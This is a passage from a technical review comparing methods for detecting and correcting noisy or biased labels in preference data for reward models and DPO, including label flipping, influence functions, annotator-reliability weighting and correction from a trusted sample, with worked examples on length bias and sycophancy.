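Flipping worked better on human labels. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues, each in a different order. They define the strength of a preference as the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's, averaged over the ten models. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, although all ten models had trained on those labels.

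Wang and colleagues then sorted the pairs by strength, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each group alone. On validation pairs, the models trained on the two lowest groups did worse than guessing. Those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing, and the other six learned something useful. Flipping the labels in the two lowest groups and training again improved accuracy considerably.

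GPT-4 agreed with the human label on only 16.4% of the 500 validation pairs with the lowest strength, which suggests that most of those labels were wrong. It agreed on 54.4% of pairs with strength close to zero and 95.6% of the 500 strongest pairs. If GPT-4 is right, flipping the labels on the lowest-strength pairs corrects far more labels than it makes wrong.

Whether flipping labels helped depended on whose labels Wang and colleagues used for testing. When they trained on the whole dataset, the model trained without flipped labels scored higher on the original human validation labels. Training with flipped labels gave steadier results on GPT-4's labels and better results overall. Wang and colleagues conclude that the unflipped model had overfitted the noise in the human labels. This is plausible, but a test set that shares the annotators' biases would produce the same result, and so would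 a GPT-4 judge with different biases.

When the chatbot was trained by reinforcement learning against the reward models, the methods that corrected or softened suspect labels made it clearly less harmful, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. They improved its helpfulness by a smaller amount.

A vote among models works against random labeling errors, because the models rarely learn them, but not against a systematic error that all ten have learned from the same annotators. In the 140-pair region, the method would flip the 40 correct labels, so every label would favor the longer response.

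### Dropping the uncertain pairs

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) train a reward model on the full dataset and keep the pairs with the largest absolute difference between its scores for the two responses. This removes the uncertain pairs, but because it ignores the recorded label, it keeps those that the model confidently misranks.

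They used HH-RLHF too, so the labels came from people. After reinforcement learning, GPT-4 compared each chatbot's responses with the ones that the annotators had preferred. The table gives the chatbots' win rates, with the best result from several subset sizes in the last two columns:

| Starting model | All pairs | Random subset | Pairs with large differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
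| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

The best subsets held 40% to 60% of the data. With DPO, the win rate rose from 66.8% to 73.6%. When Lin and colleagues kept the pairs with the smallest differences instead, the reward models' accuracy fell below 50%.

The labels on uncertain pairs seem to contain little information. GPT-4 judged 512 of the training pairs twelve times each. It agreed with the human label less than half the time on the fifth of pairs with the smallest differences, compared with 83% on the fifth with the largest.

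The filtered reward models weren't noticeably more accurate on test pairs. Their "calibrated accuracy", the average probability they gave to the recorded label, did rise, so they had mainly become more confident. Larger differences in reward act like a weaker drift penalty, which could explain some of the chatbots' improvement.

Lin and colleagues also measured sycophancy, persona traits and attitudes linked to advanced AI risks in the filtered Llama 2 reward models. The scores fluctuated a good deal as the share of data changed, but overall the filtered models matched the unwanted behaviours less often than the baseline did. Lin and colleagues conclude that the filter essentially preserved the original level of risk. Training on confident pairs didn't make the models clearly more sycophantic. The tests didn't cover length bias.

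### Training on the hardest tenth

The best case for hard pairs comes from Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They score each pair with a preference-trained version of Llama-3-8B and keep the 10% with the smallest implicit reward gap, which is the DPO reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. They then train a different model on these pairs.

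Qi and colleagues justify selecting pairs with small gaps by arguing that pairs near a gap of zero have the largest gradients and are the most uncertain. The gradient argument assumes that no gap is negative, because DPO's weight keeps rising as the gap falls below zero. But the method ranks pairs by the signed gap, so it first selects those where the scoring model's ranking most strongly contradicts the label. If that ranking contradicts more than a tenth of the labels, it contradicts every label in the selected tenth.

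The selected pairs nevertheless worked well for DPO training. Each cell gives the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the length-controlled one:

| Dataset | Source of labels | All pairs | Hardest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | People | 16.5%, 17.8% | 16.7%, 17.9% |
| Skywork | Synthetic | 17.5%, 18.1% | 19.4%, 20.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Synthetic | 16.8%, 18.4% | 19.5%, 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | Synthetic | 17.9%, 18.7% | 19.4%, 19.9% |

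On UltraFeedback, the raw win rate rose by 2.7 points but the length-controlled rate didn't change, so the whole gain may come from the judge's bias toward longer answers. On Skywork and RLHFlow, the gain remained after controlling for length. On the human-labelled SHP there was hardly any gain, but training on a tenth of the data matched training on all of it, which is useful in itself.

On RewardBench, reward models trained on all the pairs had a higher total score than those trained on selected pairs for three of the four datasets. With Skywork, training on the selected pairs lowered accuracy on reasoning from 83.5% to 61.4%.

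The method also tends to pick long responses. In Skywork, the average length of preferred responses rose from 2,057 tokens in the full dataset to 2,198 in the selected tenth, and that of rejected responses rose from 2,337 to 2,506. To check whether length explained their results, Qi and colleagues trained a reward model on the longest tenth of the pairs. It scored 73.0% on RewardBench, compared with 71.9% for a random tenth and 75.9% for their own selection, so length can account for perhaps a quarter of the advantage over random choice. Training on long pairs also needn't teach a preference for length, since Skywork's rejected responses are longer on average than its preferred ones, both before and after selection.

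### Why the results disagree

Qi and colleagues also tested Selective DPO, and by length-controlled win rate it did no better than a random 10% of the data on any of the four datasets. This contradicts Gao and colleagues less directly than it seems to. Qi and colleagues limited every method to 10% of the data, whereas Gao and colleagues kept 50% and found that training on too small a share of easy pairs gave poor results. Qi and colleagues also describe Selective DPO as selecting by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, which is not the procedure Gao and colleagues describe.

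The studies also mean different things by difficulty:

| Study | What makes a pair hard | What changes in training |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Low p under the model in training | Very hard pairs lose weight |
| Gao and colleagues | High loss under models trained on the other half of the data | The hardest half goes |
| Wang and colleagues | Negative average margin under ten reward models trained on the same data | The lowest 20% get the opposite label |
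| Lin and colleagues | Small absolute difference in reward | Roughly the most uncertain half goes |
| Qi and colleagues | Low signed margin under a model aligned beforehand | Only the hardest 10% stay |

A pair can be easy by one of these measures and hard by another. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) compares two common rules. One keeps pairs with a large explicit margin, where an outside reward model scores the two responses far apart. The other keeps pairs with a small implicit margin, where the language model's own DPO rewards barely separate the responses or contradict the label. The rules often conflict. In one of the paper's examples, the outside reward model had labelled a wrong answer as preferred, but the language model gave the correct answer a higher implicit reward (−3.4 against −8.9). The first rule would discard this mislabelled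 pair because its explicit margin was small, and the second would keep it because the implicit rewards contradict the label.

Pairs can also be hard because the two responses are nearly tied. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) shows that in both UltraFeedback and the Argilla dataset, AI judges scored the two responses less than one point apart in about half of the pairs. It keeps such pairs in training but applies the DPO loss only to easy pairs. Difficult pairs get an ordinary supervised loss, which trains the model to imitate the preferred response without comparing it to the other. This avoids pushing apart the probabilities of two similar responses, but if the judge chose the preferred response for its length, the model still learns to write like it.

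For systematic error, the most important difference is which data the scoring model was trained on. Gao and colleagues' models and Wang and colleagues' reward models were trained on the dataset that they then scored, so they tend to share its biases and rate its biased labels as easy. Qi and colleagues' scoring model was trained on other data. If it has no preference for length and the dataset does, the labels that wrongly favour length will be rated as hard, and the selected tenth will contain many of them. If the scoring model favours length and the annotators didn't, the selected tenth will contain many correct labels for short responses. Qi and colleagues warn that the selection may inherit a biased scoring model's limitations, but when the bias is towards length, selecting pairs where the model disagrees with the labels could help.

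AI judges labelled all the datasets except HH-RLHF and SHP, which have human labels, and they also decided which chatbots were better. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and ArmoRM labelled the pairs that Liu and colleagues used for Llama 3. A single AI judge repeats its biases across the whole dataset, so these labels probably contain a larger share of systematic errors than human ones do. When GPT-4 labels the training data and GPT-4 Turbo scores the result, a method that fits the judge's biases more closely will look like an improvement. The length-controlled win rate corrects only for the bias related to length.

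Methods that adjust the labels during training tend to assume that errors are random. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, consider responses that appear in few comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response whose reward is lower by 1 still wins 27% of the time, and if the pair is compared only once, that wrong result may be the only one in the data. Their method changes the labels gradually during training so that untrustworthy pairs stop affecting the model. Together with a change to the training objective, this beat DPO by up to 13 points on AlpacaEval 2 after controlling for length. Collecting more comparisons would also correct these random errors, but it would not correct errors that come from a habit annotators share.

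### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies controls the type of error. A direct test would take preference pairs with trusted labels and corrupt the same number of labels in two copies of the data, at random in one and by a rule in the other, such as choosing the longer response. It would then train on each copy with extra weight on hard, uncertain or easy pairs, and measure accuracy as well as length bias or sycophancy. A brief search found no such experiment, but it could have missed one.

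Simple arithmetic gives an idea of what it might find. Take the earlier dataset of 1,000 pairs with 100 wrong labels, either scattered at random or all within the region of 140 pairs where the shorter response is better. Suppose that the reward model has learned the majority preference for each kind of pair, and that a developer acts on the 40 pairs with the highest losses:

| Action on the 40 hardest pairs | Wrong labels left, random errors | Wrong labels left, shared preference for length |
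|---|---|---|
| None | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Drop them | 60 of 960 | 100 of 960 |
| Flip their labels | 60 of 1,000 | 140 of 1,000 |
| Train on nothing else | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

All 40 of the hardest labels are wrong when annotators err at random but correct when they share a preference for length, so in the second case dropping or flipping those labels makes the data worse. Training on those 40 alone still wouldn't produce a good reward model, because the shorter response is preferred in every pair and the model could learn only to prefer short answers.

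As before, the result reverses if the wrong labels are in the minority within the region. The hardest labels would then be the wrong ones, as the ferry-trip label was for the Mistral model, and it would be right to drop or flip them.

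## Which methods find biased labels that difficulty misses?

A high loss shows that a model's prediction differs from the label, but not which of the two is wrong. To find out, a developer needs other information, such as a trusted set of labels, a record of who gave each label, or an idea of what causes annotators to make mistakes.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Statisticians introduced the idea in the 1970s, and Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply it to reward models. They score each training pair by its effect on a separate validation set:

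influence = −(∇L_val)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

The last term, ∇ℓ, is the gradient of the pair's own loss, which is larger when the model disagrees with the label. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse converts the pair's gradient into a shift in the model's parameters, which is larger in directions where the other training pairs constrain the model less. The first term, ∇L_val, is the gradient of the validation loss, and it converts the shift into a change in that loss. A positive score means that giving the pair more weight would make the model worse on the validation set, so its label is suspect.

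In the 140-pair region, the reward model has converged to a 71% probability that the longer response wins. The only parameter is the longer response's reward minus the shorter's. The gradient is −0.29 for each of the 100 wrong labels and 0.71 for each of the 40 correct ones, and the Hessian H is 0.71 × 0.29, or about 0.20. If the shorter response wins every such pair in the validation set, the validation gradient is 0.71 per pair. Each wrong label then has an influence of +1 and each correct one −2.5, so the method flags the wrong labels. If the longer response wins every validation pair instead, the training losses stay the same, but the scores become −0.4 for wrong labels and +1 for correct ones, and the method flags the 40 correct labels.

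The inverse of H is impossible to compute exactly for a large model. Min and colleagues' reward model has 42 million parameters, so H would have about 1.8 million billion entries. Min and colleagues instead use an existing approximation that needs only products between pairs' gradients, and they compress each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 pairs, compressing the gradients took 11 hours and computing the scores took about a minute and a half.

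### Finding planted length and sycophancy errors

Min and colleagues tested the method on 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. To add a length bias, they picked 20% of the pairs and labeled the longer response in each as preferred, which flipped 6.56% of the labels in the dataset. For sycophancy, two language models rated every response from 1 to 5. The researchers reversed the label where the preferred response was slightly less sycophantic, which flipped 4.17% of the labels. They then trained a reward model on each dataset for four epochs.

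The validation sets came from held-out pairs in the same data. The length set consisted of the 2,629 pairs in which the shorter response had won, and the sycophancy set consisted of the 171 pairs in which the less sycophantic response had won.

The table compares influence with two measures of difficulty and two measures of how far a pair lies from the validation pairs in the reward model's internal features. Each figure is an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen flipped pair is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unflipped one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

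| Score | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Low label probability | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| High entropy | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Distance from the average validation pair | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance from nearby validation pairs | 0.582 | 0.533 |

Difficulty was a weak sign of a biased label, even though these biased labels should have been fairly hard to fit. If the training pairs resembled the held-out ones, Min and colleagues flipped only about 15% of the labels that had favoured the shorter response, so most of those labels were unchanged. The reward model may have memorised many of the flipped labels over four epochs, which would have made them look easier. Where biased labels are in the majority, as in the 140-pair region, the model gives them a higher probability than the correct labels.

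An AUC of 0.8 still leaves many false alarms. To catch 80% of the length flips, or about 790 pairs, a developer using influence would also flag about 4,700 unflipped pairs. Using label probability, the developer would flag about 9,000. (Some of the unflipped pairs will have contained genuine mistakes by the annotators.)

Part of influence's lead over difficulty on length bias comes from knowing the rule behind the flips. Every length flip produces a pair that the longer response won, so a developer could flag all such pairs by counting words. If the longer response had originally won 57% of the training pairs, as it did in the held-out data, this would give an AUC of about 0.69, higher than either measure of difficulty. When Min and colleagues used held-out pairs that the longer response had won as the validation set, the AUC fell to 0.202, close to what reversing a ranking with an AUC of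 0.8 would give. They acknowledge that influence may be tracking verbosity more than quality.

They also asked two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which response in each pair was more helpful. At the same false alarm rate, influence caught 5.3 percentage points more of the length flips than GPT-4o and 14.8 points more of the sycophancy flips. A current model might well close those gaps.

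### Does reversing the flagged labels help?

Min and colleagues reversed the labels with the highest influence and retrained the reward models. In the length-bias experiment, reversing 9.84% of labels raised accuracy from 49.9% to 64.1% on validation pairs where annotators had preferred the shorter response, but lowered it from 44.9% to 38.1% on the others. Weighted by the number of pairs, overall accuracy rose from about 47% to 49%, which is no better than guessing. The reward model trained on the original labels already picked the shorter response about 58% of the time, whichever one the annotators had preferred. The reversals made the reward model favor shorter responses more, but did little to improve how well it judged quality.

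The sycophancy results are more encouraging. Reversing 6.26% of labels raised overall accuracy from about 64% to 70%, compared with 68% for a reward model trained on the original labels. But the two validation sets together have only 321 pairs, and more than half of those had already been used to choose which labels to reverse.

The method also found mistakes in the original labels, where none had been planted. Min and colleagues had four people, two of them authors, judge the 100 most suspicious pairs without seeing the labels. For length, the judges disagreed with 47 labels, agreed with 38 and called 15 pairs ties. Among 100 random pairs, they disagreed with 13 labels. For sycophancy, they disagreed with 55 of the suspicious labels and 33 of the random ones. Reversing all 100 labels flagged for length would correct 47 but spoil 38, so it makes more sense to have someone recheck them.

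About 50 validation pairs were enough to detect length bias and about 100 to detect sycophancy, but the pairs had to resemble the training data. When they came from HelpSteer2, whose prompts are real users' requests to ChatGPT, the AUC for detecting length bias fell from 0.800 to 0.620. At that level, influence is hardly better than label probability, which needs no validation set. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) also reports promising results from filtering noisy preference data by influence, but it covers only one small dataset because influence takes so much compute to calculate.

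Annotators can also use influence to change their habits. In a simulation by Min and colleagues, an expert and a non-expert both judged responses by a weighted sum of correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The expert counted verbosity slightly against a response, while the non-expert counted it in favour. The researchers used 432 pairs labelled by the expert to score 8,218 labelled by the non-expert, then adjusted the non-expert's weights to separate the helpful pairs from the harmful ones. The two agreed on about 73% of labels at first, and the adjustment raised this by 15.8 percentage points. Real annotators would find it harder to make such adjustments, because they don't judge responses using four explicit weights.

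### Weighting annotators by their reliability

Many datasets have labels from dozens or hundreds of people, some more careful than others. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed estimating the correct labels and each person's reliability together, by alternating between the two. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, adapt this approach to preference training. Let η be an annotator's reliability, the probability that a label from this person is correct. The method repeats the following steps:

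1. Estimate the probability w that each label is correct, using w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)], where p is the label probability.
2. Train the language model on each pair with weight w for the recorded label and 1 − w for the opposite one.
3. Set each annotator's η to the average w of their labels.

If p is 0.1 and η is 0.9, w is 0.5, because the model's low probability exactly offsets the annotator's high reliability. The two labels then have equal weight, and training moves the model's prediction for that pair back towards 50/50.

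This works well when one careless annotator disagrees with several careful ones, but a shared habit can reverse it. Suppose that four raters judge the same set of pairs, in all of which the shorter response is better. Three of them always choose the longer response, and the fourth always chooses correctly. Everyone starts with a reliability of 0.9, and the model starts by fitting the raw labels. If the model then fits the weighted labels exactly in each round, the estimates change as follows:

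| Round | Reliability of each biased rater | Reliability of the careful rater | Model's probability for the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.90 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 79% |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 88% |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.10 | 97% |
| 4 | Nearly 1 | 0.003 | 99.9% |

By the second round, the method gives the careful rater's labels slightly less weight than their opposites, and by the fourth, it trains the model on the opposite of almost every label this rater gave. If the raters also judged an equal number of pairs where the longer response was better, all four would agree on those, and the careful rater's estimated reliability would fall only to about 0.5. The method would still reverse this rater's labels wherever the four disagreed.

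Knowing who gave each label doesn't help in this case, because the raters who agree most with one another appear the most reliable. The kind of shared strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe could have the same effect.

Cao and colleagues prove that the reliability estimates converge to the true values if the model's predictions already match people's true preferences. They warn that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels, so their experiments begin with models already trained to follow instructions. The estimated reliabilities stayed close to the true ones in a test with added random noise, but Cao and colleagues did not test errors that annotators share.

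The method did improve training on real disagreement. In tests with MultiPref, a preference dataset labeled by 227 people, reliability weighting raised the length-controlled win rate of a DPO-trained Llama 3 model on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7% to 41.1%, and that of a Mistral model from 28.8% to 31.8%. Most annotators ended with a reliability near 1, but some ended much lower. These people may have been careless, or they may have had different tastes from the majority.

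Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as coming from one person when the data had no annotator names. The Mistral model's length-controlled win rate still rose from 28.5% to 35.5% when η started at 0.9, but only to 30.9% when η started at 0.99.

Some labels that the method rejected had wrongly favoured a longer response. In one example, the prompt asked for a single number to classify a text about a film. Both responses began with the right number, but the preferred one went on to invent and answer further questions. The method estimated a 3.7% chance that this label was correct. It can therefore catch such errors when the model has learned the correct preference from other pairs.

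### Modelling which labels flip

Another approach lets the chance of a mistake depend on the pair instead of on the person. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give every pair its own flip probability ε, so the model's probability for the recorded label becomes

(1 − ε)p + εp′, where p′ = 1 − p

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this quantity. The gradient weight is

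(1 − 2ε)p(1 − p) / [(1 − 2ε)p + ε]

With ε = 0.1, a pair at p = 0.1 has a weight of 0.40, compared with 0.90 under DPO. A pair at p = 0.9 has a weight of 0.09, compared with 0.10. RE-PO gives the same weights to pairs labelled by an annotator with a reliability of 0.9. If ε is above one half, the weight becomes negative and training pushes the model towards the opposite label.

The method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), uses a logistic model to predict ε from features of the response pair. It alternates between training this model and the language model. The features are the mean and absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log probabilities and DPO rewards.

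Because the differences are absolute, the features are the same whichever response won. FA-DPO can learn that annotators make more mistakes when responses are long or differ greatly in length, as Xu and colleagues intended, but not that a label is more likely to be wrong when the longer response won. It therefore isn't designed to detect a preference for longer responses.

Adding a feature for which response won wouldn't show whether labels were flipped. In the 140-pair region, 71% of labels favour the longer response. This fits equally well with a true preference of 71% and no flips, a unanimous preference for the longer response with 29% of labels flipped, or a unanimous preference for the shorter one with 71% flipped. Choosing between these explanations requires the model's predictions from other data or an outside assumption about length. Xu and colleagues' guarantee for the logistic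 model likewise assumes that the language model's preferences are accurate.

Within those limits, the method performed very well. Xu and colleagues generated flip probabilities from the features and reversed every label whose probability was above 0.8, setting the overall share of flips in advance. FA-DPO had to estimate the pattern from the length features alone. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy on clean test pairs was as follows:

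| Model and dataset | DPO | Best of four other methods | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, UltraFeedback | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| Pythia 1B, HH_Golden | 58.6% | 62.0% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 65.0% | 66.6% | 78.9% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 62.1% | 64.4% | 78.5% |

In this experiment, every label in the affected part of the data was wrong, so small-loss selection would have had no correct labels to find there. FA-DPO recovered because the other 60% of labels were untouched, which let the language model learn response quality from them, and because the flips followed a pattern that FA-DPO's features could largely describe. The flips didn't favour longer or shorter responses as such. On UltraFeedback with no added flips, FA-DPO raised the Pythia model's accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1% but left its win rate almost unchanged.

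### Correcting many labels with a few

A developer who can get trusted labels for a small random sample of the pairs can correct for the bias without finding the individual mistakes. The developer measures the average difference between the ordinary and trusted labels on the sample, then subtracts it from the ordinary labels' average for all the pairs. Suppose that in a region like the one with 140 pairs, ordinary labels favour the longer response 71% of the time. In a random sample of 50 such pairs, ordinary labels favour it 70% of the time and trusted labels 20%. The ordinary labels in the sample are 50 points too high, so the corrected share for the whole region is 21%.

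Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, apply this correction to the gradient at every training step. Their aim is to combine scarce human labels with plentiful ones from an AI teacher. Write g for the average gradient from trusted labels on the small sample, g′ for the gradient from teacher labels on the same sample, and G for the gradient from teacher labels on the large dataset. The model trains on

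g′ + a(g − g′) + b(G − g′)

With b = 1, this simplifies to G + a(g − g′), the teacher's gradient plus a fraction a of the measured difference. A full correction (a = 1) removes the teacher's bias on average, but it also adds noise, because the sample is small. Earlier methods always used a = 1. Frankel and colleagues show that, with unlimited teacher labels, the best value is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

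where B is the size of the teacher's bias, n is the number of trusted labels and S measures the variation in their gradients that the teacher's can't explain. A very biased teacher therefore gets nearly the full correction and a good one gets little. The method adjusts a and b automatically during training.

In one experiment, the teachers were smaller reward models whose mistakes were concentrated on matters of style such as verbosity and formatting. Frankel and colleagues trained a reward model on the Skywork dataset, treating its own labels as the truth for 5% of the pairs and using a teacher's labels for the rest. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs:

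| Teacher | Agreement with the dataset's labels | Trusted labels only | Both kinds pooled | Full correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scorer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align was best in every row. For the two weakest teachers, pooling the labels without a correction did worse than using the trusted ones alone. In the last row, using an untrained scorer as the teacher still raised accuracy by 5 points, even though it agreed with the dataset only at chance, so some of the gain must come from something other than what the teacher has learned.

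These results show that a small sample can correct a biased AI teacher. To correct crowd workers the same way, a developer would treat them as the teacher and collect the sample from annotators with more time or expertise. The sample must contain the same kinds of pairs as the rest of the data, since a difference measured on cooking questions may not apply to medical ones.

### When the developer knows the direction of the bias

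A developer who can name a bias may be able to block it without any trusted labels. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses a reward model that scores each response on named behaviours and adds up the scores, weighted by learned coefficients. Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, produced the preference labels following a written constitution that discourages sycophancy. The fitted coefficient for sycophancy was still positive, so the labels had rewarded it. Ordinary reward models can hide such a preference, but here it was visible in the coefficient.

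The paper then fits a second version in which desirable behaviours can't have negative coefficients and undesirable ones can't have positive coefficients. This prevents sycophancy itself from raising the score, but the labels that favoured it remain in the data and could still raise the coefficient of a related behaviour, such as warmth.

The methods fail in different circumstances:

| Method | What the developer needs | When it goes wrong |
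|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | A validation set with similar prompts and less bias than the training labels | The validation set is more biased than the training labels |
| Reliability weighting (RE-PO) | Raters with mostly independent errors, and a reasonably accurate starting model | Most raters share a habit that the model also learns |
| Modelling flips (FA-DPO) | Features that predict where labels flip, and enough correct labels elsewhere | The features can't describe the habit |
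| Correction from a sample (ABC-Align) | Trusted labels on a random sample of the same data | The trusted labels share the bias |
| Constrained coefficients | The direction of each bias | The bias affects behaviours that aren't on the list or seem desirable |

### When the trusted set shares the bias

A trusted set can contain some errors and still be useful. In the 140-pair region, influence scores correctly flag the wrong labels as long as the validation labels favour the longer response less than 71% of the time. If they favour it 50% of the time, each wrong label still has an influence of +0.3 and each correct one −0.75. At 71%, every score is zero because the reward model already fits the validation labels as well as it can. Above 71%, the scores flag the correct labels instead.

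ABC-Align misses biases that the trusted and ordinary labels share. If both favour the longer response equally often, *g* − *g′* is zero on average, so the measured bias *B* is zero too. The method then lowers *a* towards zero and relies almost entirely on the ordinary labels.

Min and colleagues avoided this problem without collecting new labels for their validation sets. They took labels from the same kind of annotators and kept only those that went against the suspected habit. An annotator who favours length will seldom choose a shorter response by mistake, so these labels are probably more accurate than average. But a validation set in which the shorter response always wins also counts against longer responses that deserved to win, and accuracy on those pairs dropped.

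Filtering in this way works only for a habit that the developer already suspects. Having other people judge a random sample could also reveal unsuspected habits, provided that those people don't share them. Experts may share them too, and the clinicians who compared medical answers, for example, may also favour length.
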